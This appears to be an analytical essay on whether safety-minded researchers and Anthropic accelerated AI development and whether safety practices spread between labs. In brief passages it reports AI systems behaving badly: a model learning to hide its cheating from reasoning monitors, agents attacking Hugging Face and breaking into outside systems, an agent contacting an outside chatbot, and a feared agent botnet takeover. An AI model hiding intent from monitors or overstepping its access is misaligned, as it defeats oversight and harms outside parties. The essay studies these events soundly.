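Dario Amodei, later Anthropic's chief executive, ran safety research at OpenAI and wanted a language model good enough for people to discuss their values with it. He worked with Alec Radford, who had built the first GPT, and their teams trained larger and larger versions. In January 2020 ten researchers, four of whom later helped found Anthropic, published the scaling laws, simple formulas that predict a language model's error from its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used to train it. In the paper's main fit, error is proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the computing power cuts error by about 11 percent.

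That gain is small for a tenfold increase, but it is predictable, so an executive could now estimate what a much larger model would achieve before buying the chips. The idea was also within others' reach, since researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had published similar formulas in 2017.

The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote a history of OpenAI, reports that Amodei then pressed to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, at a time when a few dozen chips counted as a lot. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale as fast as possible but not release the result immediately, so that it had time to make the model safe. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, and Hao writes that Amodei's group felt Altman had manipulated them over that decision.

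Other companies were already building larger language models:

| Model | Developer | Announced | Parameters (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 |
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | August 2019 | 8.3 |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 |

The largest model grew about elevenfold in the year before February 2020. At that rate, a model the size of GPT-3 would have appeared in early 2021, about eight months later than GPT-3 did. This estimate is probably too low, because Nvidia, Google and Microsoft had all seen GPT-2 before they announced their models, so the trend already includes some of OpenAI's influence, and because each further tenfold increase costs far more than the last. The estimate is also crude, partly because size is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

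The best evidence for a longer delay is how slowly rivals moved even after GPT-3. Hao reports that Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, urged his division to pool its computing power for one giant model, and that Google's leaders didn't agree until ChatGPT alarmed them. Researchers at Meta asked for similar resources and didn't get them. DeepMind did move some resources into language models. Geoffrey Irving had joined it from OpenAI's safety team in 2019 with a memo in favour of scaling them. So researchers at other labs were persuaded by GPT-3, but their companies committed large sums only after ChatGPT.

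People worried about risk were responsible for only part of this. Transformers, the type of neural network behind all these models, came from ordinary researchers working on language at Google, as Paul Christiano pointed out in the discussion under his *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Radford's idea of training them on large amounts of text was also unrelated to AI safety. Altman and Brockman also wanted a bigger model, for their own reasons. The size of the jump in 2020 is the hardest part to imagine without Amodei.

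### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model on people's judgements instead of a written rule. People compare two of the model's answers to the same request and pick the better one. Researchers use many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to give higher scores to answers people are more likely to prefer. The main model then writes answers, and training shifts it towards those that score well.

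Christiano, Amodei and their co-authors demonstrated RLHF in 2017 on video games and simulated robots, with human feedback on less than 1 percent of what the system did. The method offered safety researchers a way to teach goals that nobody can write down exactly. It also proved commercially useful. After its initial training, a language model only continues a text, so it may follow a question with more questions. After RLHF, it usually tries to answer, stays on the subject and declines some requests that would embarrass the company that owns it. Customers want these behaviors, so the same research can count as both safety work and product development.

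Christiano, who took over OpenAI's team working on RLHF for language models when Irving left, still thinks the work did more good than harm. Researchers can't study how RLHF fails, such as by rewarding answers that merely look good, until someone makes it work. More ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same components. As for speed, he thinks RLHF added little to the value of AI products at the time and others would soon have developed it. Companies could also have trained models to imitate good answers written by people, with nearly the same results.

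Christiano also thinks holding back would have gained little time. If labs had scaled more slowly, chips would still have improved, and companies could later have made a larger and more sudden jump. He would rather have transformative AI arrive when a training run costs $10 billion than when it costs $1 billion, because spending would then have less room to jump. He expects most useful safety work to happen on systems close to the dangerous kind, so he values months gained long before that less. One reader objected that it would be better still if everyone then chose not to rush.

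Christiano "wildly" guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is about four days. But both are his judgement of his own work and aren't based on any measurement.

### The dispute over ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and it reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, argued in his replies to Christiano that RLHF accounted for most of that success. OpenAI had offered GPT-3 for more than two years without a similar response. The only other lab focused on capabilities that had set up RLHF was Anthropic, whose staff overlapped with OpenAI's. Christiano gave more weight to ChatGPT's chat format, how easily people could try it,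 and the public's ignorance of how good language models had already become.

Habryka and Christiano disagree less about dates than their language suggests. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT brought in about $10 billion of extra investment, compared with $200 to $500 billion for AI as a whole in 2023. Christiano accepted that this was possible, and estimated that a 2 to 5 percent increase in investment would bring general AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Overall, he estimated that releasing ChatGPT brought general AI forward by one to four weeks.

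Habryka estimated ChatGPT's effect at 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the money ChatGPT drew in would go more directly into general AI than most AI investment does, making it three to five times as effective. That multiplier raises Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks to 3 to 10 weeks. The rest of Habryka's estimate comes from a small chance that ChatGPT changed the race much more, by setting Google and Microsoft against each other. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, so RLHF would account for at least 4 to 8 weeks on his numbers, but close to nothing on Christiano's view.

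It is unclear whether a chatbot needed RLHF to be a viable product. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released in February 2023, called itself Sydney and sometimes threatened or insulted users. Habryka took this as evidence that a chatbot without RLHF was not viable. But the claim that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF was an outsider's guess, and Sydney could also search the web, which gave users new ways to provoke it. Comparisons between OpenAI's own models were no more conclusive. Christiano thought the version with RLHF seemed only modestly better, and OpenAI may have changed other parts of its training at the same time.

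Another reader argued to Christiano that his work achieved nothing if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by speeding up AI if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner or differently can matter a great deal, and that costs have to be weighed against benefits. This is right, but it also weakens part of his defence. If RLHF came a year early, safety researchers gained up to a year of study, and companies gained up to a year of better products. If he credits the work with the benefits of coming early, he can't dismiss the costs by saying others would have done it anyway.

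Christiano made a more damaging concession elsewhere in the discussion. He thought the main argument that safety-minded people had done harm was about their part in training language models, not about RLHF. He also admitted that the more advanced methods needed models about 100 times larger than he had expected. Safety researchers would therefore have lost less than he had assumed by leaving RLHF to others.

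### The split that created Anthropic

Remmelt Ellen, who has helped run the research programme AI Safety Camp, argues that Anthropic's founders acted as moderate accelerationists throughout. At OpenAI, he says, they scaled GPT-2 and GPT-3, published the methods, and helped win over Microsoft. In April 2019, OpenAI showed Bill Gates an enlarged GPT-2, and by Hao's account the demonstration overcame his doubts about Microsoft's $1 billion investment. That investment paid for most of the computing power behind GPT-3. Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and that Amodei's circle removed most of the obstacles.

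The founders then built a competitor. Hao reports that they felt pressed for time because the scaling laws implied that the cost of training a leading model would keep rising. In 2021 Anthropic announced its first funding round, $124 million led by Tallinn, and expected to focus on research at first. It withheld its first Claude model in 2022, but in 2023 it told investors that it planned to spend about $1 billion on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. That July Claude could read about 75,000 words at once, three times as much as ChatGPT, and in October 2024 Anthropic released an agent that could operate a computer. Ellen concedes that none of these products went far beyond what rivals had.

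His other complaints are more about Anthropic's conduct than its speed, since a company could do everything he describes without speeding up AI development. He says it promoted voluntary safety policies and lobbied to remove pre-harm enforcement from SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor later vetoed. He also objects to its work for the American military, and he thinks it campaigns about dangers it can address with little sacrifice while neglecting those that would require more.

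Ellen calls his own essay unbalanced. An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 replied, without giving details, that many of the essay's factual claims were wrong and that Hao was not a reliable source on the company. The dates support part of the defence, since Google declared its "code red" in December 2022, three months before Anthropic first released Claude to customers. Anthropic therefore didn't start the race that followed ChatGPT.

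If Anthropic had never existed, its founders would have worked somewhere else. They had fallen out with Altman over the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3, so they probably wouldn't have stayed at OpenAI. If they had gone to Google, they might have persuaded its leaders to scale up its models sooner, and Google had far more computing power than a start-up. Their departure may have slowed OpenAI for a while, since it lost several people who had built GPT-3.

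Tallinn has made the same kind of argument about money. He says that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds, and that without him Anthropic would probably have started with ordinary venture capital, though the names of safety-minded investors may have helped it recruit. This is plausible for the first round but less obvious for the second, which Anthropic raised when it had about 40 staff and no product on sale. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who also funded work on AI risk, led that round with about $500 million, four times the entire first round, before investors had seen from ChatGPT what a language model could earn.

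### How strong the evidence is for each event

Nearly every event in this history changed who was in front. The evidence that it changed the date varies much more:

| Event | Evidence that it changed who | Evidence that it changed when | Estimate, and its basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early funding of DeepMind | Strong | Moderate for AI that learns by trial and error, weak for language models | No figure |
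| Founding of OpenAI | Strong | Moderate | At least a few years for a product like ChatGPT: Ellen's guess, from rivals' slowness |
| Scaling laws and GPT-3 | Strong | Fairly strong | About eight months for a model of that size: extrapolated from the table of models above |
| RLHF | Moderate | Weak, and disputed | A few days for all of Christiano's work at OpenAI: his own guess |
| Release of ChatGPT | Strong | Strong for investment, weak for general AI | 1 to 4 weeks (Christiano) or 8 to 16 (Habryka): guesses about investment |
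| Founding of Anthropic | Strong | Weak up to 2022, moderate since | No figure |

Ellen's estimate of years and Christiano's of weeks can both be right, because they refer to different dates. Ellen is estimating when a popular chatbot would have appeared, and Christiano when general AI will. Suppose that ChatGPT had come two years later. Chips would have been better by then, the first chatbot would have been more impressive, and investors would have rushed in faster. If this had recovered three quarters of the lost time, general AI would arrive only six months later. Much of the argument about whether safety-minded people sped up the race is about what fraction of the lost time would have been recovered, which nobody has measured. Ellen expects a smaller fraction than Christiano does, because chipmakers expanded production in response to the boom, and without it there would have been fewer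 chips available for catching up.

The estimates also can't be added together, because they overlap. Suppose OpenAI brought a chatbot forward by 36 months, and there was a 50% chance that nobody would have founded OpenAI without DeepMind. DeepMind's early backers would then be responsible for an expected 18 months of acceleration and OpenAI's founders for 36, but the total would still be 36 months because it already includes the 18.

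## Whether safety research and practices spread from one lab to others

Dario Amodei accepts that a leading lab speeds up the field. He defends Anthropic by arguing that its example also makes other labs more careful, an effect he calls the "race to the top". If the effect is strong enough, a lab could add to the competition and still lower the total risk.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives recruitment as an example of how practices spread between labs. He writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then take more interest in the practice "almost without fail". But he names neither the practices nor the companies, and he has a strong motive to believe that founding Anthropic was a good idea. His claim still needs to be checked against dates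 and documents.

A lab can copy a safety method that another lab has published, or match a rival's public safety commitment because recruits, customers or journalists would notice if it didn't. Legislators can also require every lab to do what the leader already does. But one lab adopting a practice after another doesn't prove that the first influenced the second, because both may have responded to the same government or the same outside researchers.

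### Frontier safety policies

Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy, and others followed:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a draft of its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its framework, and days later 16 companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish one |
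| February 2025 | The Seoul deadline arrives, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon publish theirs |
| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53, which requires such policies from large developers |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, which has similar requirements from 2027 |

Only three of the 16 companies had a detailed policy before the Seoul summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Four more companies later made the same promise. METR's December 2025 edition lists 12 companies with published policies.

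The order of events fits a race to the top, but it also fits other explanations. METR, not Anthropic, introduced the idea of these safety policies in 2023. The British government asked leading labs for their policies before its AI summit that November, and OpenAI published its draft the following month. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit, and several large companies didn't publish theirs until the month of the deadline. Governments probably influenced those companies more than Anthropic did.

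If the Seoul deadline would have come without Anthropic, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have waited for it, then Anthropic's example brought OpenAI's policy forward by about 14 months and Google DeepMind's by about nine. Anthropic's influence was larger if the summit's organisers could get companies to agree only because some already had such policies. It helps a government a great deal when it can point to a company that already does what it is asking for.

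The policies differ considerably in substance. METR checked the 12 for nine elements, including these:

| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight of the policy | 12 |
| Security against theft of the model | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
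| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Six policies have all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an Abu Dhabi company. The promises that could cost a company most, such as halting development, are less common than promises of oversight. The count records only whether an element is present, so a firm promise and a vague one score the same. xAI's policy, for instance, describes procedures that the company "may utilize". The policy of Cohere, a Canadian developer, deals with malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, and has no capability thresholds.

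On biological weapons, the leading labs agree on substance as well as format. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all set a threshold at the point where a model gives significant help to someone with only a basic technical education. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI. These baselines matter because a lab that used its rivals' current models as the baseline could call its own model harmless as soon as an equally dangerous one was on sale.

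SB 53 made part of this practice compulsory in California. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that includes thresholds for catastrophic risk, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for a violation. Before the law, a company that broke its own policy mainly risked embarrassment. But each developer still chooses its own thresholds, so the law gives a company a reason to promise less. The European Union's code of practice is stricter on one point, because it requires signatories to define at least one level of risk that their model has not yet reached, which makes them plan for more dangerous models.

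Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. California's legislature had already passed a stronger bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed, so California might well have passed some law without Anthropic's example. The voluntary policies probably made SB 53 easier to pass, because the largest developers already had most of the documents it required. They may also have encouraged legislators to require only those documents instead of setting a common standard.

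### A tool for reading models' internals

Research methods are easier to trace than commitments because researchers cite each other. The sparse autoencoder, a tool for studying what happens inside a language model, is one method that clearly spread. A single neuron in a language model usually responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network trained to describe the model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a very long list. Many features correspond to one recognisable idea, such as a city or a type of programming error.

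Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published an influential demonstration of sparse autoencoders on a very small model in October 2023. In June 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. That August, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a public set of more than 400 autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind papers both cite Anthropic's work, and both labs put serious computing power into using the method themselves.

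Other labs would probably have found this method without Anthropic, though perhaps later. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, who did not work at a frontier lab, published a very similar method in September 2023, a few weeks before Anthropic did. Anthropic added staff, computing power and attention. Its ideas also spread when people changed jobs. Neel Nanda, who had worked on interpretability at Anthropic, went on to lead Google DeepMind's interpretability team.

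Wide adoption doesn't show that a method makes models safer. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4's internal activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model performed like one trained with about a tenth of the computing power, so the features missed a lot. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's team reported that simpler methods detected harmful requests better, and gave the autoencoders lower priority. If every lab follows the same leader, they can all spend a year on an approach that proves less useful than they hoped.

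### Joint work between labs

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and they published the results that August. Anthropic's tests put models in simulated high-stakes situations, often over long conversations. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's o3 model was better aligned than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so Anthropic had something to learn from OpenAI despite its stronger reputation for safety. Anthropic explained the exchange by saying that "no single research team" could think of every useful test.

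No law or customer required this exchange, so it is better evidence of voluntary cooperation than the safety policies are. But it depended on both labs having people who could design such tests, and a commercially driven lab without an alignment team would have had little to offer in return.

A second joint project concerned models that write out their reasoning before they answer. People or other AI systems can check this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and several outside organisations published a joint paper on this way of monitoring models and warned that it could stop being possible. OpenAI had found earlier that year that when it penalised a model for writing down plans to cheat, the model learned to cheat without writing them down. The joint paper recommended that developers measure how readable their models'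 reasoning is and consider this when training and releasing them.

The paper's two lead authors were Tomek Korbak, of Britain's AI Security Institute, and Mikita Balesni, then at Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception. Some of the most important evidence came from OpenAI. The case shows that safety research can spread between labs without starting at Anthropic, the lab most identified with safety, although it still needs researchers inside the labs who care about safety.

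### Outside evaluators inside the labs

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators. These are outsiders with ongoing access similar to an employee's, who check whether a lab follows its own safety rules and report incidents. Sam Altman called this "a great idea, and we will do the same", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. Business Standard reported that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also praised the essay, but it quotes no pledges from either.

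Altman made his promise on the same day and in much the same terms, so it is the best-documented case of one lab matching another. OpenAI's actions on that promise are harder to credit to Anthropic.

Anthropic's own start with embedded evaluators was uneven. It first chose Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, and agreed to pay for its work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. It also describes an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the lab they assess. Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish their main findings "without editorial control". But unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that as late as October 5 Anthropic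 and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions.

By October 15 Anthropic had agreed much more generous terms with METR, which Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) set out the terms, of which Apollo's are among the most detailed:

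| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI picks the staff Apollo can talk to, and can withhold information for security or commercial reasons |
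| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| What staff say | No special rule reported | Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently |

OpenAI's other agreements are narrower. METR will examine one large training run. Transluce, a research nonprofit, has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

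Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but objects that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was a central purpose of Amodei's proposal. Balesni had since joined OpenAI and was one of three safety researchers it had recently fired. He recalled seeing evaluators bargain for small improvements in access. Altman had already promised them employee-like access, so Balesni asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" Being fired may have biased him against OpenAI, but the published terms support his complaint.

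GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, recommends continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate serious problems. OpenAI and Transluce's six-week project can't meet that standard, though they intend to follow it with a longer one in early 2027.

Outside reviews were growing before Amodei's essay. METR's *Featured Research* lists evaluations done with developers since March 2023, starting with GPT-4 and Claude. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's approach to outside testing. In early 2026, according to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In July 2026, Hassabis proposed an industry-funded body that would review models for up to 30 days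 before release, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026).

Political pressure was growing too. OpenAI presented its November agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and didn't mention Altman's pledge. California sued the company around the same time, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. So OpenAI would probably have accepted some outside assessment anyway. Anthropic's clearest contribution is the standard of employee-like access, which critics can hold OpenAI to.

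Competition also limits how far this practice can spread. Labs worry that evaluators will carry trade secrets to rivals, and one measure under discussion would bar people embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets but make it harder for a good evaluator to compare labs and notice when one has solved a problem that another still has.

### When weaker standards spread

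Labs can copy each other's retreats on safety as well as their improvements. Anthropic's policy was the first to include an exception for when rivals are careless, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI added theirs in early 2025. This order suggests Anthropic's influence about as strongly as the order in which the labs adopted the policies themselves, so anyone who credits Anthropic with starting the policies should also consider it partly responsible for the exceptions. Neither order proves influence, and every lab has its own reasons to want such an exception.

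Williams and Freund feared that other labs would use Anthropic's weaker policy of February 2026 as an excuse to weaken their own. That has not clearly happened. Meta published a fuller policy two months later, and OpenAI began rewriting its framework after its own models attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI's agreements with evaluators could set a low standard for other labs. The company published its protocols partly to encourage discussion of common norms. Another lab that signed the White House accord could copy OpenAI's short projects and restricted interviews instead of Anthropic's arrangement with METR and still claim to follow industry practice.

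### False reassurance

Some critics make the more basic objection that visible safety work makes a dangerous industry look acceptable. It may attract staff, investors and customers who would otherwise stay away, and weaken demand for binding rules.

Labs can adopt the forms of safety work without the substance. Transformer, for example, found no mention of safety tests in the DeepSeek system card. Detailed documents can also reassure people too much. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated AI research and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a survey about model use that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR's review corrected the reassurance, and Anthropic had allowed METR to make its criticism public.

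Outside reviews can inspire too much confidence, because a reader who knows only that independent experts investigated might trust the findings more than the investigators do. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI's offices and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They warned, in a statement quoted by Mother Jones, that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

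There is less evidence that safety work has reassured the public. Mother Jones describes approval of OpenAI's technology as plummeting, and California sued the company despite its promises of outside assessment. Laws later required the safety policies that labs had adopted voluntarily, so the policies evidently didn't prevent regulation, though they may have made it milder.

The charge is stronger when it concerns the people who build the models. Some people made career decisions because they believed Anthropic's promise to pause was binding, and Anthropic later dropped the promise. Amodei's account of recruitment supports the critics as well as his own case, because rivals take notice when they lose candidates over a practice, but Anthropic also gains staff for a frontier lab. This speeds up the field when a candidate would otherwise have stayed out of AI.

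## What rivals did when one lab held back

If Amodei is right about a race to the top, it is hardest to find in what other labs do after one of them slows down. A lab can copy a rival's safety test with little effort, but if it copies a rival's delay, it loses time, which is what the labs compete on.

Labs have withheld a model or paused training several times since 2019. A rival's later launch can look like a response to the delay even when the rival had planned it months earlier. A lab can't respond to a delay it doesn't know about. Training a frontier model can also take weeks or months, according to Anthropic's prospectus, which EconoTimes covered in *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), so a model that appears soon after a rival's pause was probably already under way.

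### Three early cases

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce convincing falsehoods. It released larger versions in stages and the complete model in November. By then, two graduate students had published their own copy of the full model in August, and Google had published T5, which was seven times as large, in October. OpenAI lost little by the delay, since it wasn't selling GPT-2.

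Google held back for longer and lost more. By 2021 it had a chatbot, LaMDA, that only selected people could use. Its managers worried about false or offensive answers appearing under Google's name, so they were protecting the business at least as much as the public. Two researchers who had worked on LaMDA left and founded their own chatbot company. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google opened its own chatbot to the public within four months. Google's caution probably wasn't the reason OpenAI launched, but OpenAI benefited from the lack of competition.

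Anthropic had a working version of Claude by the summer of 2022 and kept it private, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT that November started one anyway. OpenAI could hardly have followed Anthropic's example, because Anthropic had not made its restraint public. Holding Claude back delayed the chatbot boom by a few months at best, and Anthropic lost the chance to be first.

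### Four months without Mythos

The first big case of 2026 was Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills. Anthropic had trained a model of this class by February but didn't offer one to the public until June, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026). It waited because its safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks weren't ready. In the meantime it gave a few partners access so they could strengthen their defences, and in April it announced this limited release as Claude Mythos Preview.

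Anthropic had first planned to release the model in February, by Amodei's account in *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026), which suggests that it didn't need those four months for ordinary testing. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical essay by a software developer, quotes his view that the delay probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

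Rivals kept working while Anthropic held Mythos back, and DeepSeek released V4 in April. The delay may still have helped by giving companies time to find and fix weaknesses before such a model went on general sale. However, an unauthorised group got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Tech Trenches.

Amodei gave this account in October while defending himself against Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy. Calvin had accused Anthropic of simply wanting to win the race to superintelligence, citing, among other things, $500 billion of computing orders and the growing share of research that Claude leads. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei replied with a list of nine costly choices, including the Mythos delay and turning away companies under Chinese control. He had a strong incentive to present the delay as costly, and nobody outside Anthropic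 has measured its cost.

### Pauses after accidents

Most of the pauses in the summer and autumn of 2026 came after something had gone wrong. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic suspended some cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments after its models broke into outside systems, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

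The two labs stopped within weeks of each other, but each was dealing with an accident of its own and would probably have paused alone. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models again in September, after an agent had contacted an outside chatbot. The company later said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. This is a better test of how rivals respond, because the decision was public and OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to sell within weeks. Neither of its main rivals waited. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, by the count in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press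 Office* (2026). Both companies must have begun this work before September 28, so OpenAI's decision didn't cause the launches, though it left them with one fewer competitor.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On September 12, Amodei published his first essay on slowing down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

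Amodei says he did not want to slow down earlier because models in 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had little to study during a pause. With current models, he thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. The argument is reasonable, but it also excuses Anthropic for not slowing down in any of the years when it was catching up with OpenAI.

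The essay sets out three steps: companies let outside evaluators in, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first, which doesn't slow progress. Ten days later it released Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus to mean that it won't limit the pace of frontier AI on its own, and that its business will lose to rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI.

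Altman matched the promise on evaluators and agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk praised the essay but said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not address Amodei's first worry, because an unreleased model can still help build the next one. The Washington Post had noted by early November that OpenAI and Anthropic were still releasing advanced models, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

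The US and China, the two governments that mattered most, rejected the proposed slowdown. Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Alberto concludes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the slowdown won't happen.

### Why the labs couldn't simply agree to slow down

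Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell, and a joint delay of new models could look like such an agreement.

Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had stopped its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The court answered that competitors can't justify suppressing competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Labs could probably share safety research or agree on test methods with much less legal risk. For a joint limit on speed, they would want Congress to order or at least permit it.

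Without that permission, a lab can still slow down alone, but it can only hope that its rivals do the same. Labs are then in the coordination game described earlier, and their lawyers advise them not to discuss their plans with each other.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29 was the closest thing to a collective response, and Amodei counts it as support for embedded evaluators. But it is voluntary and sets no limit on the pace of development, which is not surprising because the government had just refused to slow down. A signatory can adopt all the accord's controls, audits and board oversight while training its next model as fast as its chips allow.

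### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic slowed down a little in the autumn. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company would start pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model in January instead of November. It would use the time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve the model's alignment, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse.

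When Anthropic delayed its next model, it had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Moving these staff is a sacrifice for a commercial company, because they would otherwise have been making its models more capable.

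Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in an industry where leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If a month's head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning by 1.08, as Gan assumes, losing six weeks would lower an even chance against one rival to about 47 percent. The loss is probably smaller because, according to UA.News, Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research in the meantime, which should recover some of the time.

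Anthropic also adopted a rule that it must wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on making future models more capable. Safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days, and he compares the wait to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor.

METR attributed around 80 percent of the recent doubling in Anthropic's speed to the company's own use of AI, which allows a rough estimate of how much the rule matters. If Anthropic's speed rose from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the current 2, or 40 percent. Anthropic would therefore lose between five and six days of progress if it stopped using all AI in its research for 14 days, and 24 to 36 days if it waited 60 to 90 days.

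These are upper limits, because the rule bars only the newest model and researchers can still use the previous one. So the 14-day rule tests the method more than it slows development. The main benefit is that staff get two weeks to study a model before using it to develop the next one.

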